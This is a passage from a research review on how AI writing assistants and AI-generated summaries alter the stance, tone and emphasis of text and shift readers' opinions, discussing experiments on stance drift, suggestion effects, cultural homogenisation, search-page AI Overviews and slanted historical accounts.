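AI also made writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs sounded least confident gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. Some of this difference is probably a statistical artefact, because a paragraph can get a low rating partly due to harsh readers, and the writer's other paragraph would then tend to score higher even if AI had no effect. But this artefact can't explain why the standard deviation of all the confidence ratings also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5.

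Being able to edit the AI's paragraph did little to prevent any of this. Writers changed it only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways. They might take more care over a job application or a letter to a newspaper than over a task in a paid study.

In a further experiment, 802 readers who were given 20 pence to share with a paragraph's author gave 1.56 pence more when the author had used AI. In another, with 7,996 other readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. Both effects were larger for pairs of paragraphs that readers in the main study had rated very differently. For the most similar pairs, the AI-assisted paragraphs were not detectably more persuasive.

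Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself drives these effects. But AI usually raised ratings of clarity and information, so the pairs with the largest differences probably included many in which the writer's own paragraph was poor. Readers may simply have trusted better writing more.

### Mild opinions that come out strong

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models preserve a position when no human edits the text. The researchers gave a model a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument of up to 100 words. The same model, with no record of its instructions, then read the argument and chose the stance it expressed. This resembles one person drafting an email with AI and another using AI to interpret it. The researchers ran the test 100 times for each stance on 112 debate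 topics, using nine models.

Their measure, the stance preservation rate, is the probability that the stance chosen at the end matches the one given at the start, averaged over the five stances. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it was:

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593

A score of 1 would mean that every opinion was preserved, and random guessing would score 0.2. No model exceeded 0.7 with its ordinary settings. GPT-5.4's results varied widely across the five positions, which ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Strong opinions were almost always preserved, but "agree" and "disagree" were preserved only about one time in seven. About 82% of the time, these mild opinions became the strong version of the same view.

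The rate probably overstates how often people would be misled, because a model both wrote and read the arguments. Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether society should abandon the use of AI. GPT-5.4 consistently read its own arguments for mild disagreement as strong disagreement, but most human readers never did. Other errors came from the writing, since all 20 arguments meant to express mild agreement struck most readers as disagreement. This check covered only one proposition, and an unusual one for an AI model to argue about.

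Liu and colleagues also had no human-written arguments for comparison. Even without AI, a person with 100 words to argue for a fuel tax might sound strongly in favour while only mildly supporting it. Röttger and colleagues made that comparison, and their smaller result is the better guide to what happens when people use AI to express their own views. If the five stances were evenly spaced on a 100-point scale, moving from "agree" to "agree strongly" would be a 25-point shift, over five times the average they found.

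Heavy AI use has also been linked to more neutral writing. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. Participants chose how much to use it, so those without a firm view may have left more of the essay to the model. The task may also have contributed, because models in the other two studies were given a stance to express, while participants in this one could give the model just the question. Models may exaggerate a view they are given and write a balanced answer when given none, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

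Asking for lighter edits reduces changes in meaning but doesn't eliminate them. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. When asked to correct only the grammar, a Claude model wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason, and deleted "perhaps". In Röttger and colleagues' study, readers' ratings changed by an average of 10.5 points when the model worked only from the writer's numerical rating, but still by 4.8 points when it rewrote a complete paragraph.

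### Attempts to preserve the writer's opinion

Simply telling a model to keep the writer's stance had little effect. In a follow-up with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues added such an instruction, and the increase in perceived extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to check its work against the intended stance, but this raised the preservation rate only from 0.593 to 0.613. Having the model take the view of an impartial reviewer and reason for longer before answering raised the rate to 0.775, but the extra reasoning also made neutral positions less likely to be preserved.

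Röttger and colleagues had more success by generating several paragraphs and choosing among them. They used the ratings from their main study to train two reward models, which are models that predict how people will rate something. One predicted the stance that readers would see in an AI paragraph. The other used the writer's bullet points to predict the stance that readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. The system then produced ten paragraphs and chose the one with the lowest penalty:

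penalty = w × | |p − 50| − |t − 50| |

Here p is the predicted stance of the AI paragraph and t is the predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph, with 50 as neutral. The weight w is 0.688 if the AI paragraph is more extreme and 0.448 if it is more moderate, because more writers objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. If the writer's own paragraph would score 70, an AI paragraph scoring 76 is 6 points too extreme, and its penalty is 0.688 × 6 = 4.1. An AI paragraph scoring 62 is 8 points too moderate, and its penalty is 0.448 × 8 = 3.6. The system would choose the paragraph scoring 62 because its penalty is lower, although it is further from the writer's stance.

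The formula measures only distance from neutral, so a paragraph at 30, on the opposite side of the issue, would have a penalty of zero. Such reversals are unlikely when the model works from the writer's own reasons, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a safer formula would also include direction.

This method cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The chosen paragraphs also lost about a quarter of the AI's usual gains in clarity and confidence. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so choosing paragraphs for moderation also favored vaguer and more hesitant writing.

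Röttger and colleagues warn that developers will have little incentive to reduce distortion if users like the result less. That worry is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. The system chose from only ten paragraphs and selected only for matching the stance. A system that also selected for clarity might keep more of what writers liked.

Another follow-up, with 669 people, tested whether warning the writers would help. Some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, clearer, or both. The notices made no detectable difference to how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. Each version of the notice went to fewer than 200 writers, so the experiment could have missed a change of several percentage points.

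### From producing ideas to judging them

These studies mostly concern whole paragraphs. An assistant that suggests text while a person is writing can affect the draft earlier, before the person has decided what to say. Bhat and colleagues interviewed people who watched replays of their own writing sessions, and used those interviews to describe what happens in three steps.

A suggestion first draws the writer's attention. People normally begin by searching their memories for something to say, but the assistant shows a suggestion when they pause to think. One interviewee said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." In the 2023 social media experiment, suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a typical session. Bhat and colleagues simulated when suggestions would have appeared for people writing without AI, and the total was 72 seconds. People with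 an assistant therefore seem to have spent roughly 40 extra seconds reading and judging its text.

When an assistant suggests a statement, the writer considers whether they agree with it instead of working out what they think. Many more statements can pass that test: a person might agree with a dozen statements about social media but have room for only three, so the assistant can influence which three appear without offering anything the writer rejects. One interviewee who accepted suggested criticisms of social media said they would probably have given a different reason for thinking it harmful.

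Finally, the writer adapts the suggested text. An assistant suggested to one person that social media is, overall, good for society. They deleted "overall" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. They also added their own experience, which made the text more personal, but the claim still came from the assistant.

In the session records, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' essays. Across topics, the odds that people wrote about something were about four times as high if they had seen a suggestion on it, partly because suggestions follow whatever the writer has begun.

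### Topics, styles and descriptions

Randomly assigning people to assistants that favour different topics avoids this problem. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to guests on a home-sharing site. They had trained three versions of GPT-2, an early language model, so that one mainly suggested text about hobbies, one about work and one about hospitality. They analysed the introductions of 192 people.

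People whose assistant favoured hobbies wrote an average of 19.6 words about their hobbies, compared with 10.2 for those with the hospitality assistant and 7.3 for those with the work assistant. People with the work assistant wrote 14.3 words about work, compared with about 6 in the other groups. A guest would therefore have learned different things about the same host depending on the assistant. The effect on hospitality was weaker, probably because the task led everyone to write about it. The researchers who sorted the sentences by topic knew which assistant each person had used, and this could have affected their judgments, but the differences are large.

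An assistant can also favour a culture without anyone intending it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and write an email asking their boss for leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instructions to favour any culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

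Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions, but their writing still changed. Without AI, their essays about Diwali included details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi. With AI, they more often described a generic celebration with sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The similarity in meaning and style between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical. The Indians moved towards the Americans' usual writing more than the Americans moved towards theirs.

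The emails are the most informative, since the task gave writers little reason to mention anything specifically Indian or American. A simple computer model correctly identified the writer's country for 82.9% of the emails written without AI but only 60% of those written with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so the emails written with AI retained little trace of the writer's country. But the AI group had only 65 emails. The similarity scores also come from thousands of pairs of texts by a small number of people, and treating the pairs as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

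Suggestions can also affect how a writer describes someone else. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) showed 672 people equally strong résumés from "Jennifer" and "John", two applicants for a financial analyst job. Participants evaluated each applicant in writing, with an assistant that suggested short phrases. For Jennifer, the assistant suggested stereotypically masculine traits such as confidence, stereotypically feminine traits such as warmth, or neutral traits. Its suggestions for John were always neutral.

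People who saw stereotypically male suggestions used about five more words related to competence in a typical 166-word evaluation than people who saw neutral ones. About 44% of them then trusted Jennifer over John to lead a difficult project, compared with 34% of those who had seen stereotypically female suggestions, but the difference from the neutral group was not significant. They were also less likely than the neutral group to say they would enjoy working with her more than with John (about 57%, compared with 67%), and the share who would hire her hardly changed.

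The researchers report that the stereotypically male suggestions eliminated the pay gap between the candidates. People offered Jennifer $984 less than John with neutral suggestions and $356 less with the male ones, a gap that was no longer statistically significant. But chance could explain the $628 reduction, which has a 95% margin of error of about $880, calculated from the published test statistics. People could also see the evaluations they had written while rating the candidates' traits, so their ratings may reflect what they had written rather than a changed impression of Jennifer.

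### When a changed text is a better one

Assistants also help people say what they want to say. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, suggestions of no more than ten words cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, compared with 7.5% in the social media experiment, where the suggestions were longer. People took about half of their text from the shorter suggestions. Assistants may also help people think of more to say. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites research by Doshi and Hauser in which AI widened the range of ideas available to each person, although it made different people's work more alike.

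AI suggestions may matter most to people who struggle to put a view into words. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort. Someone who recognises in a suggested sentence what they had been trying to say has gained a better statement of their view, even if they would never have written it.

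Writers' approval of a text is weak evidence that it reflects their views, because they may like its polish and overlook a change in its position. A better test is whether readers understand more accurately what the writer thinks. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate on average, even though writers considered the AI-assisted text a better reflection of their opinion.

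This test shouldn't count every inaccuracy as a harm. An immigrant who uses AI to write to a landlord may be glad if the landlord takes them for a native speaker, and the request for repairs is unchanged. But an employer who asks for a writing sample to judge an applicant's English would be misled. Writers made a similar distinction when they rated, from 0 to 100, how acceptable it was for AI to change their writing. On average, they gave 81 to making it clearer and 35 to making their political views seem more extreme. AI would improve the street closure supporter's paragraph by making the sentence about deliveries clearer, but it would distort their view by leaving the deliveries out, even if the paragraph read better without them.

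## AI summaries shown before or after other sources

Someone who looks up the arguments for closing the main street may now read an AI summary before any of the pages it summarizes. An AI summary is text that a language model writes to condense other sources, such as search results or customer reviews. Google puts its summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many results pages, and Amazon shows a paragraph beginning "Customers say" before the reviews of many products. Two experiments changed a summary's position but not its wording, to measure the effect of its position separately from the effect of its content.

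### A summary on a page of search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Each page had twelve results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. A control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from the same results, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. Half of them saw the summary at the top of the page and half in the middle.

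Participants then rated the topic on six-point scales such as "harmful" to "beneficial", said how likely they were to consume the product, and gave their view on a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The researchers intended the summaries to add no facts beyond those on the page, so a summary mainly emphasized one side by repeating it.

Average attitudes were 3.43 without a summary, 3.81 with a benefit summary and 3.05 with a harm summary. The table gives all effects as d, and positive numbers mean shifts towards the summary's side. Bold figures are statistically significant on their own.

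| | Benefit summary vs none | Harm summary vs none | Benefit summary, top vs middle | Harm summary, top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | **0.25** | **0.27** | 0.10 | **0.17** |
| Intention to consume | 0.09 | **0.21** | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Policy view | 0.04 | **0.23** | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that having a summary shifted all three outcomes. They tested both kinds of summary together, and the evidence for shifts in intentions and policy views comes mostly from the harm summaries. But chance could explain the differences between the two kinds, so the data don't show that harm summaries are more persuasive.

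Placing the summary at the top had a smaller effect. Across both kinds of summary, position significantly affected attitudes but not intentions or policy views. When each kind was tested separately, the effect on attitudes was significant only for the harm summaries. The difference between the two effects (d = 0.17 and d = 0.10) could easily be chance, so their average is a better estimate: 0.20 points on the six-point scale (d = 0.13), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.34 points. In the bell-curve calculation, a shift of that size would turn an even split into about 55 to 45.

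A summary in the middle of the page still moved attitudes by an average of 0.29 points compared with having no summary. This was about two-fifths less than the 0.49 points for a summary at the top.

The results for intentions and policy views don't rule out a small position effect. Xu and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of d = 0.20 or more, and the average position effect on intentions was about 0.09. They also departed from their preregistered analysis by testing the two kinds of summary together and adjusting for familiarity with the topic and trust in AI. They measured both after people saw the page, so the summary could have affected the answers. The adjustment probably matters little, because the unadjusted averages show almost the same differences between the top and middle positions.

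The researchers attribute the position effect to anchoring, but it could also arise because more people read a summary when it is at the top, as the examination model would predict. Among people with a summary at the top, 78% said they had noticed and read it, compared with 73% of those who had it in the middle. If that difference were the whole explanation, the top position would have increased the summary's influence by about 6%, but the increase was about 70%. The 70% figure is imprecise, and people may have read the summary more carefully at the top. Total time on the page was about 99 seconds in either case.

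Time on the page matters more for the effect of having a summary at all. Xu and colleagues report no significant differences in reading time between their five groups. Taken together, however, the four groups with a summary averaged 98.9 seconds, compared with 86.4 in the control group, a difference of 12.5 seconds (95% margin of error about 9). Some of the summaries' influence may therefore come from extra time spent reading about one side.

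About a fifth of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether the page had included an AI summary. Excluding them did not change the pattern of results, so the effect doesn't depend on people who misread the page.

### A summary before or after customer reviews

People can read a search page in any order. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) controlled the order by showing one source at a time to 278 Americans, who imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags for a friend.

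Participants evaluated each product in three stages. They first saw the product's title, picture and description from Amazon, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally the other of the two. After each stage they rated, from 1 to 5, how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The study randomly assigned each person to see either the summary first or the reviews first for all four products.

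The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgments and keeping its structure. For example, the camera's autofocus was described as fast in the positive summary and slow in the negative one. The reviews were real, and either all positive or all negative. Across the four products, each participant saw every combination of summary and reviews, so the two conflicted for half the products.

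To measure a source's influence, Wang and colleagues took the change in rating straight after it and counted movement towards the source's side as positive. If a negative summary lowers a rating from 4 to 2, its influence is 2. On average, the summaries had an influence of 0.64 on attitudes and 0.61 on purchase intent. The researchers' model gives these estimates for attitudes:

| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
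|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Negative summaries had about 2.4 times as much influence when they came first as when they came later, and positive ones about 1.9 times as much. Negative summaries may have had more influence partly because sellers write favourable descriptions, which may have started ratings high and left them more room to fall than to rise.

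The main test of order averaged the influence of summaries and reviews. Showing the summary first raised this average by 0.250 points for attitude and 0.221 for purchase intent. The influence of summaries alone rose about twice as much, by 0.503 and 0.442 points, so the influence of reviews must have changed very little. A separate comparison confirmed that reviews were about equally influential whether they came first or second.

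The positive coefficient reflects an advantage that only the summaries had. Wang and colleagues interpret the combined result as support for their prediction that people side with whichever source they see first. But if every source gained from coming first, showing the summary first would have made it more influential and the reviews less so, and the two changes would have largely cancelled out.

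One likely reason is that reviews contain details that a summary leaves out, so they add something whether they are read first or second, while a summary read after the reviews mostly repeats the same kind of information. Participants also trusted reviewers more. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." When the sources conflicted, participants left their attitude rating unchanged after 46% of the summaries but 23% of the reviews.

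The experiment can't show whether it mattered that people had written the reviews, because the reviews were also longer and more vivid. One described a camera's shutter failing in the middle of a photo shoot. Giving people the same paragraph with either an AI label or a human one would separate these explanations. It is also unclear whether participants were wise to side with the reviews, since they saw four and a real summary can draw on thousands.

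### How much of the first impression survived

A later source can undo the change an earlier one caused. Wang and colleagues' coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much of the summary's early influence remained in the final attitude rating.

A summary shown first moved attitudes by about 0.89 points. The reviews had 0.67 points more influence when they contradicted the summary than when they agreed with it. That figure is an average that includes people who read the reviews first, whom a contradiction could not yet affect. Among people who read the reviews second, the difference was therefore about 2 × 0.67 = 1.34 points. Since the sources conflicted half the time, the reviews undid on average about 1.34 / 2 = 0.67 of the 0.89 points, leaving 0.22. A summary shown last moved attitudes by 0.39 points, and nothing followed to undo that effect.

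By the end, people who saw the summary first were probably no closer to its view than people who saw it last. The gap between 0.22 and 0.39 could be chance, so it is not good evidence that showing the summary last makes it more influential. The results do suggest that showing it first matters mainly when people stop reading before they reach the other source.

### Whether people recognised the summary's influence

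After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. Reviews had an average rank of 1.33, compared with 2.31 for descriptions and 2.36 for summaries. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating further. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people underrate the influence of AI summaries. This is plausible, but people can find a source helpful even if it doesn't change their rating. Suppose someone lowers a rating after reading a negative summary, then finds the same complaints in the reviews. They may not lower it again, so the whole measured change would be attributed to the summary, but they can reasonably find the reviews more helpful because they confirmed the summary. The researchers also hadn't planned this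 analysis in advance. A better test would be to ask people how much each source had changed their rating.

### Why order mattered more in one experiment

In Wang and colleagues' study, seeing a summary first instead of second raised its influence by 0.50 points on a five-point scale, or about 13% of the scale's range. In Xu and colleagues' study, moving a summary from the middle to the top of the page changed attitudes by 0.20 points on a six-point scale, or 4% of the range.

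The timing of the questions probably explains much of this gap. Wang and colleagues asked for a rating as soon as people had read the summary, while Xu and colleagues waited until people had seen the whole page. The larger figure therefore reflects first impressions, and the smaller one opinions formed with all the sources available.

The shopping experiment also forced people to read in sequence, because they could not see the reviews until they had rated the product with the summary in front of them. On the search page, people could look anywhere, and a block of text with its own subheadings stands out even in the middle. Some people shown a summary there may have read it first, which would shrink the difference between the groups. More results also followed the middle summary, so it was not the last item on the page.

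Asking people the same question after each source may have led them to assume that their answer should change, which would inflate the influence of both sources. It may also have made them want to stay consistent with their last answer, which would reduce the second source's influence. This wish for consistency is unlikely to have mattered much, because the reviews were no less influential when they came second.

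Finally, order may matter less when people already have an opinion. Many people have one about fluoride or genetically modified food, whereas few have one about a particular changing table. Ballot order likewise matters most when voters know little about the candidates. Xu and colleagues' data only weakly support this explanation. The position of benefit summaries seemed to matter more to people less familiar with the topic, but this could be chance, and there was no such pattern for harm summaries.

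No experiment has varied these features one at a time. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang and Rieger, 2026) also found that sequence affected attitudes when 483 people got information on controversial topics from search results and AI-generated podcasts. A podcast is hard to skim, so that experiment too may show a larger effect of order than one using a page that people can scan.

### What people read in live search

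In the shopping experiment, the reviews could correct the summary because every participant had to read them, but people using a real search engine can stop after the summary. In a survey reported in Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025), 58% of US adults said they refer to AI summaries when they search, and one in ten said they consult nothing else.

People rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing records to analyse the searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with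 an overview (26% of visits) than on pages without one (16%).

These differences don't prove that the overviews reduced clicking, because Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of question than for others. The differences remained when the researchers adjusted for query length and form, but the queries could have differed in other ways that affected clicking. Some of the results pages may also not have matched what people saw in March, because the researchers retrieved them in April.

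*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a field experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some participants, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered an overview, participants who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for those who had it hidden. They made no outside clicks on 72% of these searches when the overview was shown and 54% when it was hidden. The groups did not differ meaningfully on searches that triggered no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the change.

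In an updated analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%. Links cited inside the overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. Removing the overviews did not measurably change how easily people felt they could find information, and over 95% of participants either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure.

Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, which was their position more than 80% of the time. In that position, clicks were 0.32 per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview was lower down, clicks were 0.68 per search with it and 0.69 without it. This difference could reflect a strong effect of position, or it could arise because Google chose the position and may put overviews at the top for questions that a short answer can settle. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that only an experiment that moves the overview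 could isolate the effect of position.

Eye movements suggest that users give most of their attention to the AI summary before they click anything. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people ten search tasks on pages with an AI Overview at the top. On average, participants looked at the overview for 27 seconds and the ranked results for 15 seconds, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. Position alone may not explain the difference. The researchers cite an earlier study in which advertisements at the top of a page received less attention than the first ordinary result below them. They suspect that people also read overviews because they find them interesting.

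The 15 seconds matter because people can learn from a headline or an extract without opening the page. Xu and colleagues list their unclickable results as a limitation, but their page fairly imitated the many searches in which people read the results and leave without clicking.

How often users click through to other websites varies between services and types of search. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found that users visited other websites in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can include several questions, so the gap per question may be wider. Google now gives website owners click data for its AI features. In *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, Southern (2026) describes an early check of ten sites, where the click rate for these features was less than half that of ordinary search. But in *Google AI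 Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, Schwartz (2026) reports that the rates owners have shared range from worse than ordinary search to better.

Clicking less per search also does not always mean reading less overall. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compares news searches with and without AI answers. With the answers, people next opened an ordinary result after 32.1% of searches, down from 52.9%, but they searched again after 21.6%, up from 10.4%. They made 29.4% more searches and read 5.9% more from articles. Agarwal and Sen found no such increase in searching on Google, so the increase may be specific to news, where people often have another question after reading an answer.

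People who don't open a source can't check the summary against it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compares 98,020 claims in AI Overviews with the pages they cited. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve.

None of these studies of live search measured whether people's opinions changed. Agarwal and Sen's method could be extended to test this by leaving the overview at the top for some people, moving it below the results for others, and then asking both groups for their views on a topic they had searched for. To tell whether reading the sources weakens the summary's influence outside the laboratory, researchers would also have to vary how prominent the source links are. Comparing people who opened a source with those who didn't would not be enough, because people choose whether to click.

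## What an accurate summary emphasises

A summary can pass a claim-by-claim check against its sources and still favour one side, because its writer has to choose what to leave out and what to put first. Suppose a council publishes this invented report:

> The town closed its main street to cars for six months. Accidents fell to 7, from 12 in the same months a year earlier. Shop takings fell by 4% in the first three months and returned to normal by the sixth. Deliveries took nine minutes longer on average. In a survey, 54% of residents wanted to keep the closure, 38% wanted to end it and 8% were unsure.

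Here are two summaries of it:

> **A.** Accidents fell by more than 40% during the town's six-month closure of its main street. Shop takings had recovered by the end, and most residents want to keep the closure.

> **B.** Shop takings fell and deliveries slowed when the town closed its main street to cars for six months. There were five fewer accidents, but 46% of residents did not back keeping the closure.

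Every statement in both summaries is true. A fall from 12 accidents to 7 is a fall of 42% and also five fewer accidents, and if 54% of residents support the closure, 46% oppose it or are unsure. But A leaves out the slower deliveries, and B leaves out the recovery in takings. Someone who read only B could reasonably conclude that the shops lost money for the whole six months. Reordering B's sentences would not correct that impression, because B would still omit the recovery.

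### Four accounts of two protests

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences change opinions when nobody has asked the model to persuade. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

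The researchers randomly assigned each person to read about both events either on Wikipedia or in one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, they told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions from survey data and had it write from that perspective. They describe all the versions as factually accurate.

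In *Generating the Past*, a companion study of what people learned from such texts, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) describe how they made an AI account of the strike comparable with a human one. They had ChatGPT write five factual questions based on the human account, then asked it for a 500-word overview containing the answers. The two texts therefore shared their basic facts, but five answers take up little of a 500-word text, and the model could choose the rest.

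After each account, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
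| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The default version's effect is equivalent to one reader in ten answering one point more liberally. Its size is uncertain. If the four groups were equally large, the 95% confidence interval for d would run from about 0.01 to 0.27.

Shu and colleagues attribute the default version's effect to the model's latent bias, meaning a lean it shows without being instructed to. In further tests, GPT-4o also tended to give liberal accounts of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian.

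Latent bias is a plausible explanation, but GPT-4o's text differed from Wikipedia's in more than slant. Karell and colleagues found that people remembered more facts from the AI accounts. If clearer prose helped readers remember why the workers went on strike, it could have made them more sympathetic without any liberal slant. Comparing GPT-4o's liberal and conservative versions largely avoids this problem, since the same model wrote both. Their readers differed by 0.31 points, or about d = 0.4, so deliberately slanted framing can clearly move opinions, but the evidence that unprompted slant does the same is weaker.

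People also remembered more from the slanted AI accounts than from Wikipedia, so testing readers on the facts would not have exposed the slant.

### Which readers moved

The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version moved conservatives by 0.17 points in its direction but had no significant effect on moderates or liberals. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own lean and produced less persuasive texts. The choice of events could also explain the result, because both were protests for left-wing causes, about which liberals may already have had firm views. Repeating the experiment with a tax revolt or an anti-abortion march would help separate these explanations.

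The default version had no significant effect within any of the three groups, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each. But it did shift the overall average, so it must have affected some participants, and the groups were probably too small to show this. If each group made up a third of the sample, the margin of error within a group would be about 0.16 points, so the experiment would usually fail to detect a shift of 0.10.

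### Why Wikipedia is not a neutral zero

GPT-4o and Wikipedia had different effects on readers in the experiment, which could be because GPT-4o leans left, Wikipedia leans right on these two events, or both. Everyone read one of the four accounts, so the results can't show whether Wikipedia's account also moved its readers, or in which direction.

The description of the result depends on which point is treated as zero. The midpoint between the averages for the two deliberately slanted versions is (3.36 + 3.67) / 2 = 3.515. Measured from there, the default version is 0.055 points to the left and Wikipedia is 0.045 points to the right, so they look about equally slanted. The midpoint isn't neutral either, because it depends on how strongly each set of instructions slanted the text.

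Wikipedia is still a useful comparison because many people would read it if they didn't use a chatbot. Comparing the two shows how switching changes what these people read, whichever source is closer to neutral.

### Summaries that change the tone of their source

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) compared six models' summaries of individual documents with the originals, using 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews. On average, 26.4% of the summaries had a different tone from their source, and 10.1% drew disproportionately on its opening.

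The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted a change in tone whenever the two labels differed. In a check on 500 reviews, its labels matched the reviewer's star rating 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, it would label both correctly only 85% of the time (0.92²), so up to about 15% of faithful summaries would appear to have changed tone. Three of the six models had measured rates of tone change of 14.5% to 16% on reviews. The errors probably overlap, because a review that is hard to classify is likely to have a summary that is too, but some of the measured changes must be noise.

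A fair summary can also get a different label from the original text. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), a customer praises a tablet's apps and wallpaper, complains about its storage and decides to return it. GPT-3.5's summary includes the praise, the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, which counted as a change in framing, even though the customer's decision to return the tablet shows fairly clearly that their overall view of it was negative.

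To test whether a summary leaned on the opening, the researchers divided the source into thirds and used another model to score how similar the summary was in meaning to each third. They counted the summary as leaning on the opening if:

similarity to first third > similarity to middle third + 0.05

The test does not use the last third, and Alessa and colleagues acknowledge that 0.05 is a simple rule of thumb. People also often make their main point first, so a good summary may resemble the opening.

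The averages depend heavily on which models the researchers included. With the original four, 21.9% of summaries changed the source's tone and 5.9% relied heavily on its opening. Adding Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, two newer models that each changed the tone of more than 40% of the interviews, raised both averages to the published figures. None of the six was among the strongest models available when the paper appeared, so these rates are a poor guide to today's leading chatbots.

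### The effect on shoppers

The researchers also tested whether a change of tone affects decisions. In the experiment, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 1.6 times as likely, though the university's article calls it "32% more likely". People were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

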